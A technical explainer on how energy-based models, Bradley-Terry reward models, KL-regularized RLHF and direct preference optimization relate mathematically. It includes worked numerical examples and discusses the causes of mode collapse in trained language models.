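# Reward models, energy functions and implicit preferences in aligned language models

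## What are energy functions, reward models and language model probabilities?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The developers of chat assistants first train such a model to predict ordinary writing, then train it again on human judgments about which of two answers is better. People usually call a model "aligned" after this second stage, whether or not that training went well. The aligned model still assigns probabilities to text, but we can also describe it mathematically as an energy function or a reward function. An energy function comes from statistical physics and ranks configurations by how well their parts fit together. A reward function defines success in reinforcement learning. Formulas connect all three descriptions, and some widely used training methods depend on them. Whether these formulas also support the stronger conclusion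 that a model's probabilities reveal what it wants depends a good deal on what exactly each of these objects is.

### Energy and the partition function

An energy function $E$ takes a configuration $x$, which might be an arrangement of magnets, an image or a sentence, and returns a single number. Low energy marks a plausible configuration. An energy-based model converts the numbers into probabilities:

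$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} e^{-E(x')}$$

The exponential $e^{-E}$ is positive for any energy $E$. The partition function $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials over all configurations, so dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. For example, three configurations with energies 0, 1 and 2 have exponentials of 1, 0.368 and 0.135. $Z$ is then 1.503, and the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Adding 10 to all three energies shrinks every exponential and $Z$ by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. They depend only on differences in energy, and each extra unit of energy divides the probability by about 2.72.

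Any distribution that gives every configuration a nonzero probability is an energy-based model, because $E(x) = -\log p(x)$ satisfies the formula with $Z = 1$. So we learn very little about a system from the label "energy-based". The important differences between systems are how the energy was built and whether $Z$ can be computed.

The idea is older than machine learning. The first example in Ou (2022), *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, is the Ising model, a physicist's model of a magnet. In 1982 John Hopfield applied the same mathematics to a network of two-state units with symmetric connections. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give its energy as $E(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}x^\top W x - b^\top x$, where each unit in $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $W$ holds the connection weights and $b$ holds each unit's bias. A positive weight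 between two units lowers the energy when they have the same value. If each unit switches on with a probability that depends on the current state of the others, the network is a Boltzmann machine, and in the long run it visits each state with probability proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$.

LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, turned this into a general framework in which the energy could be any function, including a deep network. Their framework does not always require probabilities. To steer a robot around an obstacle, for example, the right action only needs to have the lowest energy, and the exact energies of the other actions don't matter. But raw energies come in arbitrary units, so the scores of two separately trained models cannot simply be added. They argued that the only consistent way to calibrate the energies is to turn them into a normalized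 distribution, which requires $Z$ again. In *Energy-Based Models*, a set of lecture slides, LeCun (2006) wrote that a probabilistic model must give low probability to the bad answers, and "There are too many bad answers!"

### How a language model avoids the sum

For text, $Z$ can have an enormous number of terms. A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations 40 tokens long. Computing $Z$ for an energy over whole continuations would mean summing $50{,}096^{40}$, or about $10^{188}$, terms.

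An autoregressive language model, which covers practically all the familiar ones, never faces that sum because it normalizes one token at a time. Given the text so far, the network computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarizes the context. A final layer turns the hidden state into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function exponentiates them and divides by their total:

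$$\pi(y_t = v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{\ell_{v'}}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response already written, and $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$. A logit is a negative energy. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, the same probabilities as the energies 0, 1 and 2 above. The denominator is also a partition function, but it has only about fifty thousand terms, so a computer can easily compute it at every step.

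The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a response is "Try again", followed by the special token that ends a text. If the three tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.18, the product of the three. Its log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, $-0.92 - 0.69 - 0.11$, or about $-1.71$, and its energy is the negative of that, 1.71. No further normalization is necessary, because token probabilities that sum to one at every step yield response probabilities that sum to one overall, provided the model always stops eventually. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) accordingly classes autoregressive models as the locally normalized members of a larger family of energy-based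 models over sequences.

To compute the correct probability of the next token from an energy over complete texts, one would have to add up $e^{-E}$ over every possible continuation of each candidate token. Dai and Du describe an autoregressive model as a network that learns to approximate this sum directly, without carrying out the addition. This allows exact sampling and exact maximum likelihood training. But the network approximates each sum separately, and in general one cannot recover the parameters of an underlying whole-text energy from the result. This matters for reward models because a reward for a complete answer is such a whole-text quantity.

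One can also have both at once. Deng and colleagues kept an ordinary language model fixed and multiplied its probabilities by a correction:

$$P(x) = \frac{P_{LM}(x)\, e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

This is a residual energy-based model. The energy scores the entire sequence at once, as *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) also stresses, and only has to correct the language model's errors. Deng and colleagues trained a second network as a classifier to assign low energy to real passages and high energy to passages written by the language model. To generate text, they drew 10,000 continuations from the language model and picked one at random with weights $e^{-E}$. On news text, one version reduced test perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step) from 17.57 to about 14.6. Human raters preferred that version's text to the plain model's on 56% of passages,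 and preferred the text of a larger version with extra pretraining data on 59%.

Those gains are modest. Machine text has simpler structure than human text, so the classifier can succeed by learning the machine text's flaws, and the correction then mostly removes the language model's worst samples. The energy is therefore meaningful relative to the language model it was built to correct, and the same values could be useless with a different model.

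Dai and Du's tutorial, dated December 2, 2026, applies the energy interpretation much more broadly, treating classifiers, image generators, language models and preference training as energy-based models. They differ in which energy they use, how it is sampled or minimized, and how it is fitted to data. Dai and Du acknowledge that this unification explains how methods relate but not which works better, and that two methods that fit the same energy can behave very differently in practice. A mathematical identity between two formulas is therefore weak evidence about how similarly two trained networks will behave.

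### From comparisons to a reward model

None of the probabilities so far have anything to do with quality. For that, developers show people a prompt $x$ with two responses and ask which is better. The standard way to turn the choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that each response has a reward $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

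$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. With rewards 2 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39 and 1, and the first response should win $7.39/8.39$, or 88%, of comparisons.

The right-hand side is the energy-based formula again, with two configurations, energies $-r$, and a partition function of 8.39. As with energies, adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, so rewards of 102 and 100 also predict 88%. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons between answers to the same question cannot determine whether a good poem deserves more reward than a good proof. The gap between two rewards is meaningful because it is the logarithm of the odds that one response beats the other. Rewards of 4 and 0,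 for example, predict 98%.

This is an assumption about people's preferences, which can violate it. If response A beats B 88% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 98% of the time. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The three reward gaps (A minus B, B minus C and C minus A) must sum to zero, so no rewards can reproduce this pattern. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every comparison.

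Fitting works through the logistic loss. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the current rewards are 2 and 0 and the annotator picks the response with reward 2, the loss is 0.13 and training barely changes the rewards. If the annotator picks the other response, the loss is 2.13 and the gradient on the reward gap is more than seven times as large. Over many comparisons, the updates cancel out when the predicted win rates match the observed ones, insofar as any rewards can match them. If annotators always agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and only early stopping or some other restraint keeps the rewards finite.

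The function $r$ is usually a trained language model with a different final layer. Engineers replace the layer that produces one logit per vocabulary token with a single row of weights $w$. The network reads the prompt and the complete response, and the reward is $r(x,y) = w^\top h$, where $h$ is the hidden state at the last token. A network like this, which takes in a text and outputs one number, is an explicit reward model. The energy network of Deng and colleagues has nearly the same architecture, except that it averages the hidden states over all positions before reducing them to a number. The number's meaning depends mostly on the training examples. Their network learns to separate human text from machine text, while a reward model learns to separate chosen from rejected answers. Their classifier also judges texts one at a time, which gives its scores a definite zero point that pairwise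 comparisons don't provide.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train a language model. Developers start from a pretrained language model and usually fine-tune it on answers written by people. They keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference model. They then sample pairs of responses, have people choose between them, and fit a reward model to those choices. Next, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Training on the reward alone would push the policy toward text that the reward model overrates. The objective is therefore the expected reward minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model. This divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$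 over the policy's own responses. The policy that maximizes this objective is a residual energy-based model with the reference model as its base, and direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this fact to avoid training a separate reward model.

### Signs and scales

Physicists look for low energy, while the goal in reinforcement learning is high reward, so from here on reward appears in energy functions as $-r$. All logarithms are natural.

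| Quantity | What it scores | Better or likelier when | What one can add without effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy $E(x)$ | a whole configuration | lower | one constant for all configurations |
| Logit $\ell_v$ | one possible next token | higher | one constant for all tokens at that position |
| Log-probability $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ | a whole response | higher (0 at most) | nothing |
| Reward $r(x,y)$ fitted to comparisons | a whole response | higher | any constant for each prompt |

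The original papers use $\beta$ in two different ways. LeCun and colleagues multiply the energy by $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ sharpens the distribution. In RLHF, $\beta$ divides the reward, as in $e^{r/\beta}$, so a large $\beta$ weakens the reward's influence and keeps the policy close to the reference model. From here on, $\beta$ has its RLHF meaning. Dai and Du write $\lambda$ for the same quantity.

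### Likely, highly scored, aimed at

When people say that an aligned model represents some behavior as wanted, they may mean that the behavior is likely, that it gets a high score, or that the model aims at it. The formulas relate likelihood to score but have no term for what the model aims at.

The probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ describes how often a model outputs response $y$ to prompt $x$, and it has some awkward properties as a measure of what is wanted. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so long answers are nearly always less likely than short ones, whatever their merits. An answer with ten equally good phrasings splits its probability among them. The ranking can also depend on whether we compare tokens or whole responses. In an example from Dai and Du, one first token leads to a single response with probability 0.4, and another leads to three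 responses with probability 0.2 each. The second token is the more likely opening, with probability 0.6, even though the most likely response begins with the first.

A response is highly scored if some reward function gives it a large number, but it can still be very unlikely. Suppose that in a residual model, one text has base probability 0.001 and energy $-2$, and another has base probability 0.5 and energy 0. The first has the better score because its energy is lower, but it is still 68 times less likely. A score's effect on a policy also depends on how the score is used. Parshakova and colleagues treated the unnormalized probability from an energy-based model as a reward, and observed that a policy trained to maximize it would tend to put all its weight on a few sequences. They instead trained their policy to sample sequences in proportion to their scores, which preserves variety.

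Saying that a system aims at a result is a causal claim. It means that the system behaves as it does because the behavior leads to a result the system represents, and that it would find another way to that result if circumstances changed. No probability or score establishes this. In an Ising magnet, for example, the most likely states are those in which neighboring spins line up. One can validly define a reward as the magnet's negative energy, so that aligned states score highly, but the magnet is not pursuing alignment. A language model is far more complicated, and it may well contain something that deserves to be called a goal. Showing that it does would require evidence about what the network computes to produce its next token, and about what it does when the usual route to a high reward is blocked.

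## Why does training on a reward aim at an energy-based model?

Written out for one prompt $x$, the RLHF objective is the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The formula contains no energy, but exactly one distribution maximizes it, and that distribution is a residual energy-based model:

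$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Its energy is $-r/\beta$.

### Deriving the optimum

Fix the prompt and leave it out of the notation. Both sums in $J$ average over the same policy, so we can merge them:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

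The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. It sums to $Z$ instead, so it equals $Z\,\pi^*(y)$. Substituting this gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the largest possible value of $J$ is $\beta \log Z$, and only $\pi^*$ reaches it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof and also shows that if a network can represent only some distributions, the best of them is the one with the smallest divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same problem as approximating the energy-based model.

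*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the optimum by setting the derivative of $J$ to zero under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. At the optimum, $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ has the same value for every response, so shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. (DPO solves this condition for the reward instead of the policy.) The logarithm comes from the KL divergence, and inverting the logarithm produces the exponential. Dai and Du show that other divergences lead to other families of distributions, so the exponential form results from the chosen penalty, not from reward maximization in general.

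### Three answers and the role of β

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. At $\beta = 1$ the unnormalized weights are $0.6 \times e^0 = 0.6$, $0.3 \times e^1 = 0.82$ and $0.1 \times e^2 = 0.74$. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.15, gives the fourth column.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
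| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

C has the highest reward, but at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy gives B more often than C, because the reference model started with B three times as likely. C becomes the most likely answer only when $\beta$ falls below about 0.91. At $\beta = 1$, a policy that always answered C would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of $\log 10 = 2.30$, for a total of $-0.30$. The unchanged reference model scores 0.5, and the optimal policy scores 0.77.

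Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every reward. If the rewards come from a Bradley-Terry model, people prefer C to B with odds of $e^1$, or 2.72 to 1. When $\beta = 1$, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of C against B by the same factor.

Developers of reasoning models often use verifiable rewards, where a program gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. Dymetman shows how to translate $\beta$ into a target accuracy in this case. If the reference model is right with probability $p$, the optimal policy is right with probability

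$$\mu = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

A target accuracy of 90% requires a $\beta$ of 0.228 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.455 if it is right half the time. A training run covers prompts of widely varying difficulty, so one value of $\beta$ sets different targets for different prompts. At 0.228, a prompt that the reference model gets right 1% of the time has a target accuracy of 45%.

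### Reward as evidence

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, in which a prior times a likelihood, divided by a normalizing constant, gives a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) develop this reading in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior over texts, and the reward supplies the evidence. They assume a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" for a given text with probability $e^{r}$. For instance, if $r$ is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

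Probabilities cannot exceed one, so this construction needs rewards that are never positive. That is a mild requirement, since we can subtract a constant from every reward without changing the optimum. Subtracting 2 in the example gives rewards of $-2$, $-1$ and 0, and likelihoods of 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Multiplying the likelihoods by the reference probabilities and normalizing gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, as before.

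The difficulty is choosing $\beta$. Halving it squares every likelihood, which amounts to counting the same evidence twice, and human comparisons don't determine how many times to count it. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such settings. Their view also doesn't explain why, in experiments, expected reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. And calling $\pi^*$ a posterior doesn't mean that a trained model believes anything about which answer is right.

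This reading is useful mainly because it separates the choice of a target from the attempt to reach it. A model can behave badly because the reward was wrong or because training missed the target, and these problems need different fixes. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, which means training a model toward any chosen target distribution. Korbak and colleagues also doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework, because reward maximization degenerates without the KL term, while divergence minimization works well without reinforcement learning. But $J$ and the divergence from $\pi^*$ rank all policies identically, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer one description over the other.

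### Removing the penalty

With $\beta = 0$ only the expected reward remains, and the best policy for the three answers gives C every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse happens even with a perfect reward and good exploration, because any probability on A or B lowers the average reward. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for translation, where the best output alone might seem enough, because it lets us measure the model's uncertainty and because a language model's single most likely output is often poor.

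The difference between a small penalty and none is easier to see when answers tie. Suppose B and C are both correct, with reward 1, and A is wrong, with reward 0. Without a penalty, every split between B and C is optimal, including B alone. But as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, which preserves the reference model's 3:1 ratio. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on the answer being correct. Some recent training recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty anyway, because their developers consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

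Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, can also use a KL term to limit how far each update moves from the previous policy. Dai and Du show that this penalty affects the intermediate policies but not the one training converges to. The optimum is $\pi^*$ only if the penalty is toward the fixed reference model. In the three-answer example, suppose each update multiplies the current probabilities by $e^{r}$ and renormalizes. One update gives the $\beta = 1$ column of the table, and two give the $\beta = 0.5$ column. After five, C has 98%, and further updates push it toward 100%.

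### Distilling the target into a language model

In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) ask why we need to train anything when we already have a formula for the optimal policy. We need training because $\pi^*$ is hard to sample from. It scores whole answers, so computing its next-token probabilities requires the intractable sum over continuations.

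Some methods avoid computing the sum, but they are slow. Rejection sampling draws an answer from the reference model, keeps it with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and otherwise tries again. The answers it keeps follow $\pi^*$ exactly. In the example, it keeps 29% of answers at $\beta = 1$ and 15% at $\beta = 0.5$. With real text, the rate can be far lower. If nearly all of the reference model's answers have rewards $20\beta$ below the maximum, the method keeps about one answer in 500 million.

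Post-training avoids this by fitting an autoregressive model to the target, which Blondel and colleagues describe as distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one. Training does not require the unknown $\log Z$, which is the same for every policy and so drops out of the gradient. Dai and Du point out that fine-tuning does the work of inference during training instead of repeating it for every input.

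In ordinary distillation, a student network learns from a teacher's outputs. Here the teacher is $\pi^*$, and sampling from it takes a lot of computation, so the student generates its own answers and the reward model scores them. An excellent answer that the student never generates contributes nothing to these updates. Some set of next-token probabilities always reproduces $\pi^*$ exactly, but a student network of fixed size may not be able to compute them.

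### Detailed balance and verifiable rewards

Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, use the formula for $\pi^*$ to derive more ambitious results about trained models. One of them concerns a model that repeatedly revises its own answer. Let $T(g \mid f)$ be the probability that the model turns answer $f$ into answer $g$. The process satisfies detailed balance if a single function $V$ exists such that, for every pair of answers,

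$$\log \frac{T(g \mid f)}{T(f \mid g)} = V(f) - V(g)$$

$V$ is then an energy, and if repeated revision settles down, it visits each answer with probability proportional to $e^{-V}$.

Tan and Hong prove this for the optimal policy under two assumptions. The reward for a revision must be a difference in quality, $h(g) - h(f)$. The pretrained model must also be reversible, meaning that its probability of moving from $f$ to $g$ divided by its probability of moving from $g$ to $f$ equals the frequency of $g$ in its data divided by the frequency of $f$. The proof omits a factor of 2, since $r(f,g) - r(g,f)$ is $2(h(g) - h(f))$, but correcting this changes only the formula for $V$, and a suitable $V$ still exists. $V$ depends not only on quality but also on how common an answer is and what the model tends to turn it into, so Tan and Hong's suggestion that answers with low $V$ are usually better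 doesn't follow. A common, mediocre answer can have lower energy than a rare, excellent one, much as B is likelier than C at $\beta = 1$.

Reversibility is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose a pretrained model, asked to rewrite a paragraph, turns formal versions into casual ones, casual into brief and brief into formal, each with probability 0.8, and makes each reverse change with probability 0.1. Reversibility would require $V$ to fall by $\log 8$ at each step around the loop and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. Adding a reward of the assumed form cannot fix this, because differences in quality sum to zero around the loop. Tan and Hong justify the assumption by supposing that pairs of texts are about equally common in either order, but a correction follows an error much more often than it precedes one.

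The paper's other main result is that, for verifiable rewards, the KL divergence between the target and the current policy equals the divergence between two biased coins whose chances of landing heads are the two policies' accuracies. Accuracy alone would then measure how far training still has to go. The result holds along an idealized path, $\pi_\lambda \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\lambda r}$, as $\lambda$ rises from 0 toward $1/\beta$. On this path, the relative probabilities among correct answers stay fixed, as do those among wrong answers, so only the total share of correct answers changes.

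Real training can leave the path. Suppose the target gives 0.45 to each of two correct answers and 0.10 to a wrong one, while the trained policy gives them 0.89, 0.01 and 0.10. Both are right 90% of the time, so the divergence between them is zero if we only count answers as right or wrong. Over the three individual answers, the divergence of the target from the policy is 1.41. Tan and Hong also derive a relationship between accuracy and entropy (a measure of how spread out a policy's answers are) that other researchers had observed in experiments. Their derivation sets the target accuracy to exactly 1, which no positive $\beta$ can achieve unless the reference model is already perfect, and one term in the derivation is infinite at that value. The observed pattern may well be real, but this derivation doesn't explain it.

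### Why trained models lose diversity

A policy that almost never gives one of two correct answers is a simple example of a common problem. Reasoning models are often trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. Dymetman cites several studies in which this training made a model more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, sometimes less likely than the model it started from.

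Part of the loss of variety can come from the target itself. The usual intuition is that one direction of the KL divergence favors a single mode and the other covers them all. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that this doesn't carry over well to this kind of training. The direction of the penalty also changes the target, and they find that the targets in both directions tend to concentrate when penalties are weak or verifiable rewards are equal. By the formula for $\pi^*$, if two correct answers have equal rewards and the reference model favors one of them 100 to 1, the target also favors it 100 to 1 at every $\beta$. If the rewards differ by 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.01, the target multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, replaces the target with one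 that has several modes.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to contradict this. It proves that the KL-regularized optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The theorem is correct, but a nonzero probability can still be very small. At $\beta = 0.1$, answer A in the three-answer example has a probability of about one in 80 million.

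The remaining causes make the trained model differ from its target. Dymetman illustrates them with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it cannot represent the filtered model, which spreads its probability over all nine correct sequences. At $\beta = 0.2$ the policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on just one of them. Dymetman notes that the same restricted policy can get much closer to the filtered model when trained with the KL divergence reversed. But that version produced correct sequences only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% before training, so it kept its variety but lost nearly all the improvement in accuracy.

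Dymetman then let the policy condition on both earlier tokens, which made the target representable. Training still collapsed at small $\beta$, because the steep early gain from correctness pulled the policy toward a single answer before it could approach the target. Starting from a solution found at a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the problem. This second experiment is probably closer to the case of a large language model, which also conditions on all the preceding text. The result weakens the explanation in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which attributes collapse to the direction of the KL divergence that GRPO and similar methods minimize. When a policy can represent the target, both directions have the same minimum and differ in how training reaches it.

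*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected-reward objective itself and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the policy learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The three answers would then have probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity declines continuously without a KL penalty, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. This trade-off is worthwhile if the base model is already capable, but the penalty can prevent a weak one from learning.

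With verifiable rewards, $\pi^*$ is at least as accurate as the reference model on every prompt, so it is also at least as likely to succeed at least once in any number of independent attempts. A concentrated target can explain why a model keeps giving the same correct solution, but not why, in the studies of repeated attempts, a model solves fewer problems in a hundred tries than it did before training. Such a model has not reached the optimum, so a reward calculated from its probabilities as if it had would differ from the reward used to train it.

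## How can a language model serve as its own reward model?

To calculate a reward from a model's probabilities, we can run the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards. Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term needs only two probabilities, which language models compute easily. The second contains the intractable sum over responses, but it has the same value for every response to a prompt, so it has no effect on which response people should prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on this fact. The first term, computed for any policy $\pi$, is that policy's implicit reward:

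$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The difference in brackets is the log ratio, the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the three-answer example, the implicit reward recovers the gaps between the rewards but not their absolute values. At $\beta = 1$, the log ratios of the optimal to the reference probabilities are $-0.77$, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 minus $\log Z = 0.77$. The optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$ has implicit rewards of $-1.06$, $-0.06$ and 0.94, which are also one apart. We need to know which $\beta$ produced the policy, because using $\beta = 1$ on the second policy would double all the gaps.

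### From the reward to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. When we substitute the formula for $r$, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

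The logarithm, multiplied by $\beta$, is the gap between the two implicit rewards. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, calculates $\hat r$ from it and minimizes the usual logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the loss for an explicit reward model with $\hat r$ in place of $r$. Each pair requires four log probabilities, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference model. The policy generates no text during training, and no reinforcement learning step is needed. $Z$ also cancels for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model, a generalization of Bradley-Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices from the remaining responses, and $Z$ cancels in each choice.

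With unlimited data, the policy that minimizes this loss is the optimum of the RLHF objective, provided that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the network can represent the optimum, and the comparisons link all the responses. The last condition fails if, for example, annotators only compare A with C. The loss is then lowest whenever C is 1.23 times as likely as A, whatever the probability of B. An explicit reward model would at least assign B a score, though that score might be wrong.

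### What one update does

For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which pushes the chosen response's log probability up and the rejected response's down. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ sets the size of the push. It is the probability, according to the current implicit rewards, that the annotator would have made the other choice. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, all implicit rewards are zero, and the factor is one half. It approaches one for pairs that the implicit reward ranks badly wrong and zero for pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. (The derivation in the paper's appendix swaps the two responses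 inside $\sigma$, which would reverse this. The formula in the main text is correct.)

Suppose the policy for the three answers starts at the reference probabilities, with one adjustable score per answer, $\beta = 1$ and a learning rate of 1. If an annotator prefers C to A, the update raises C's score by 0.5 and lowers A's by 0.5.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward after |
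|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.44 | −0.31 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The implicit reward now favors C over A by 1, so a second identical comparison would have a weight of only 0.27. B's implicit reward has also risen, although the annotator never saw B, because A's lost probability went to both B and C. In a real network, responses also share parameters, so an update can have less orderly side effects, such as lowering the probability of the chosen response.

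A is still more than twice as likely as C after this update. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that DPO's predictions compare changes in probability relative to the reference model, not raw probabilities. They define contextual preference accuracy as how often a policy has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other one. By this measure, the updated policy gets the pair right, even though it still gives the worse answer more often.

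As with an explicit reward model, the updates cancel once the predicted win rates match the observed ones. Without the weights, the updates would on balance favor the more popular answer at any gap, so the gap would keep growing. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted method on summarization, and it produced summaries that were mostly the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

They also tested DPO with a known reward by training GPT-2-large to continue movie reviews and scoring the results with a sentiment classifier. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The two methods have the same theoretical optimum, so the difference must come from how training approaches it. The classifier also always preferred the more positive review, whereas the Bradley-Terry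 model assumes noisy choices. With such consistent labels, widening the gap in implicit reward between the two reviews always lowers the DPO loss, so the good result depended on stopping before the gaps became extreme. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. The largest models had 6 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

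### One reward from each class

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, because adding such a function changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the optimal policy. They prove that if $\beta > 0$ and the reference model gives every response a positive probability, every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is some policy.

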